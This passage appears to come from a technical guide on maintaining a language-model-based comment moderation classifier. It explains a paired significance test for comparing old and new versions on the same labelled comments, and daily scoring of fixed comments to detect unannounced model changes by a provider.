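After every update of the classifier or its underlying language model, the site should run the old and new versions on the same labelled comments. This takes fewer labels than two separate samples, because only the comments on which the versions differ matter. Suppose they differ on 40 of 1,000, and the old version is right on 28 of these and the new one on 12. Accuracy has fallen by only 1.6 points, but the statistic for such paired results is

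$$\frac{(28-12)^2}{28+12} = 6.4$$

which is above the 5% limit of 3.84. The simulated updates by Sahoo and colleagues are one reason for this check. The stored comments should include recent ones from the audit, or the check will say little about current slang.

A provider may also change a language model without notice. The site can detect this by scoring the same few hundred comments every day. Because the texts never change, a lasting change in their scores suggests that the model, the prompt or the software has changed. The site would then need new reference windows and a new temperature before it could trust the other alarms.
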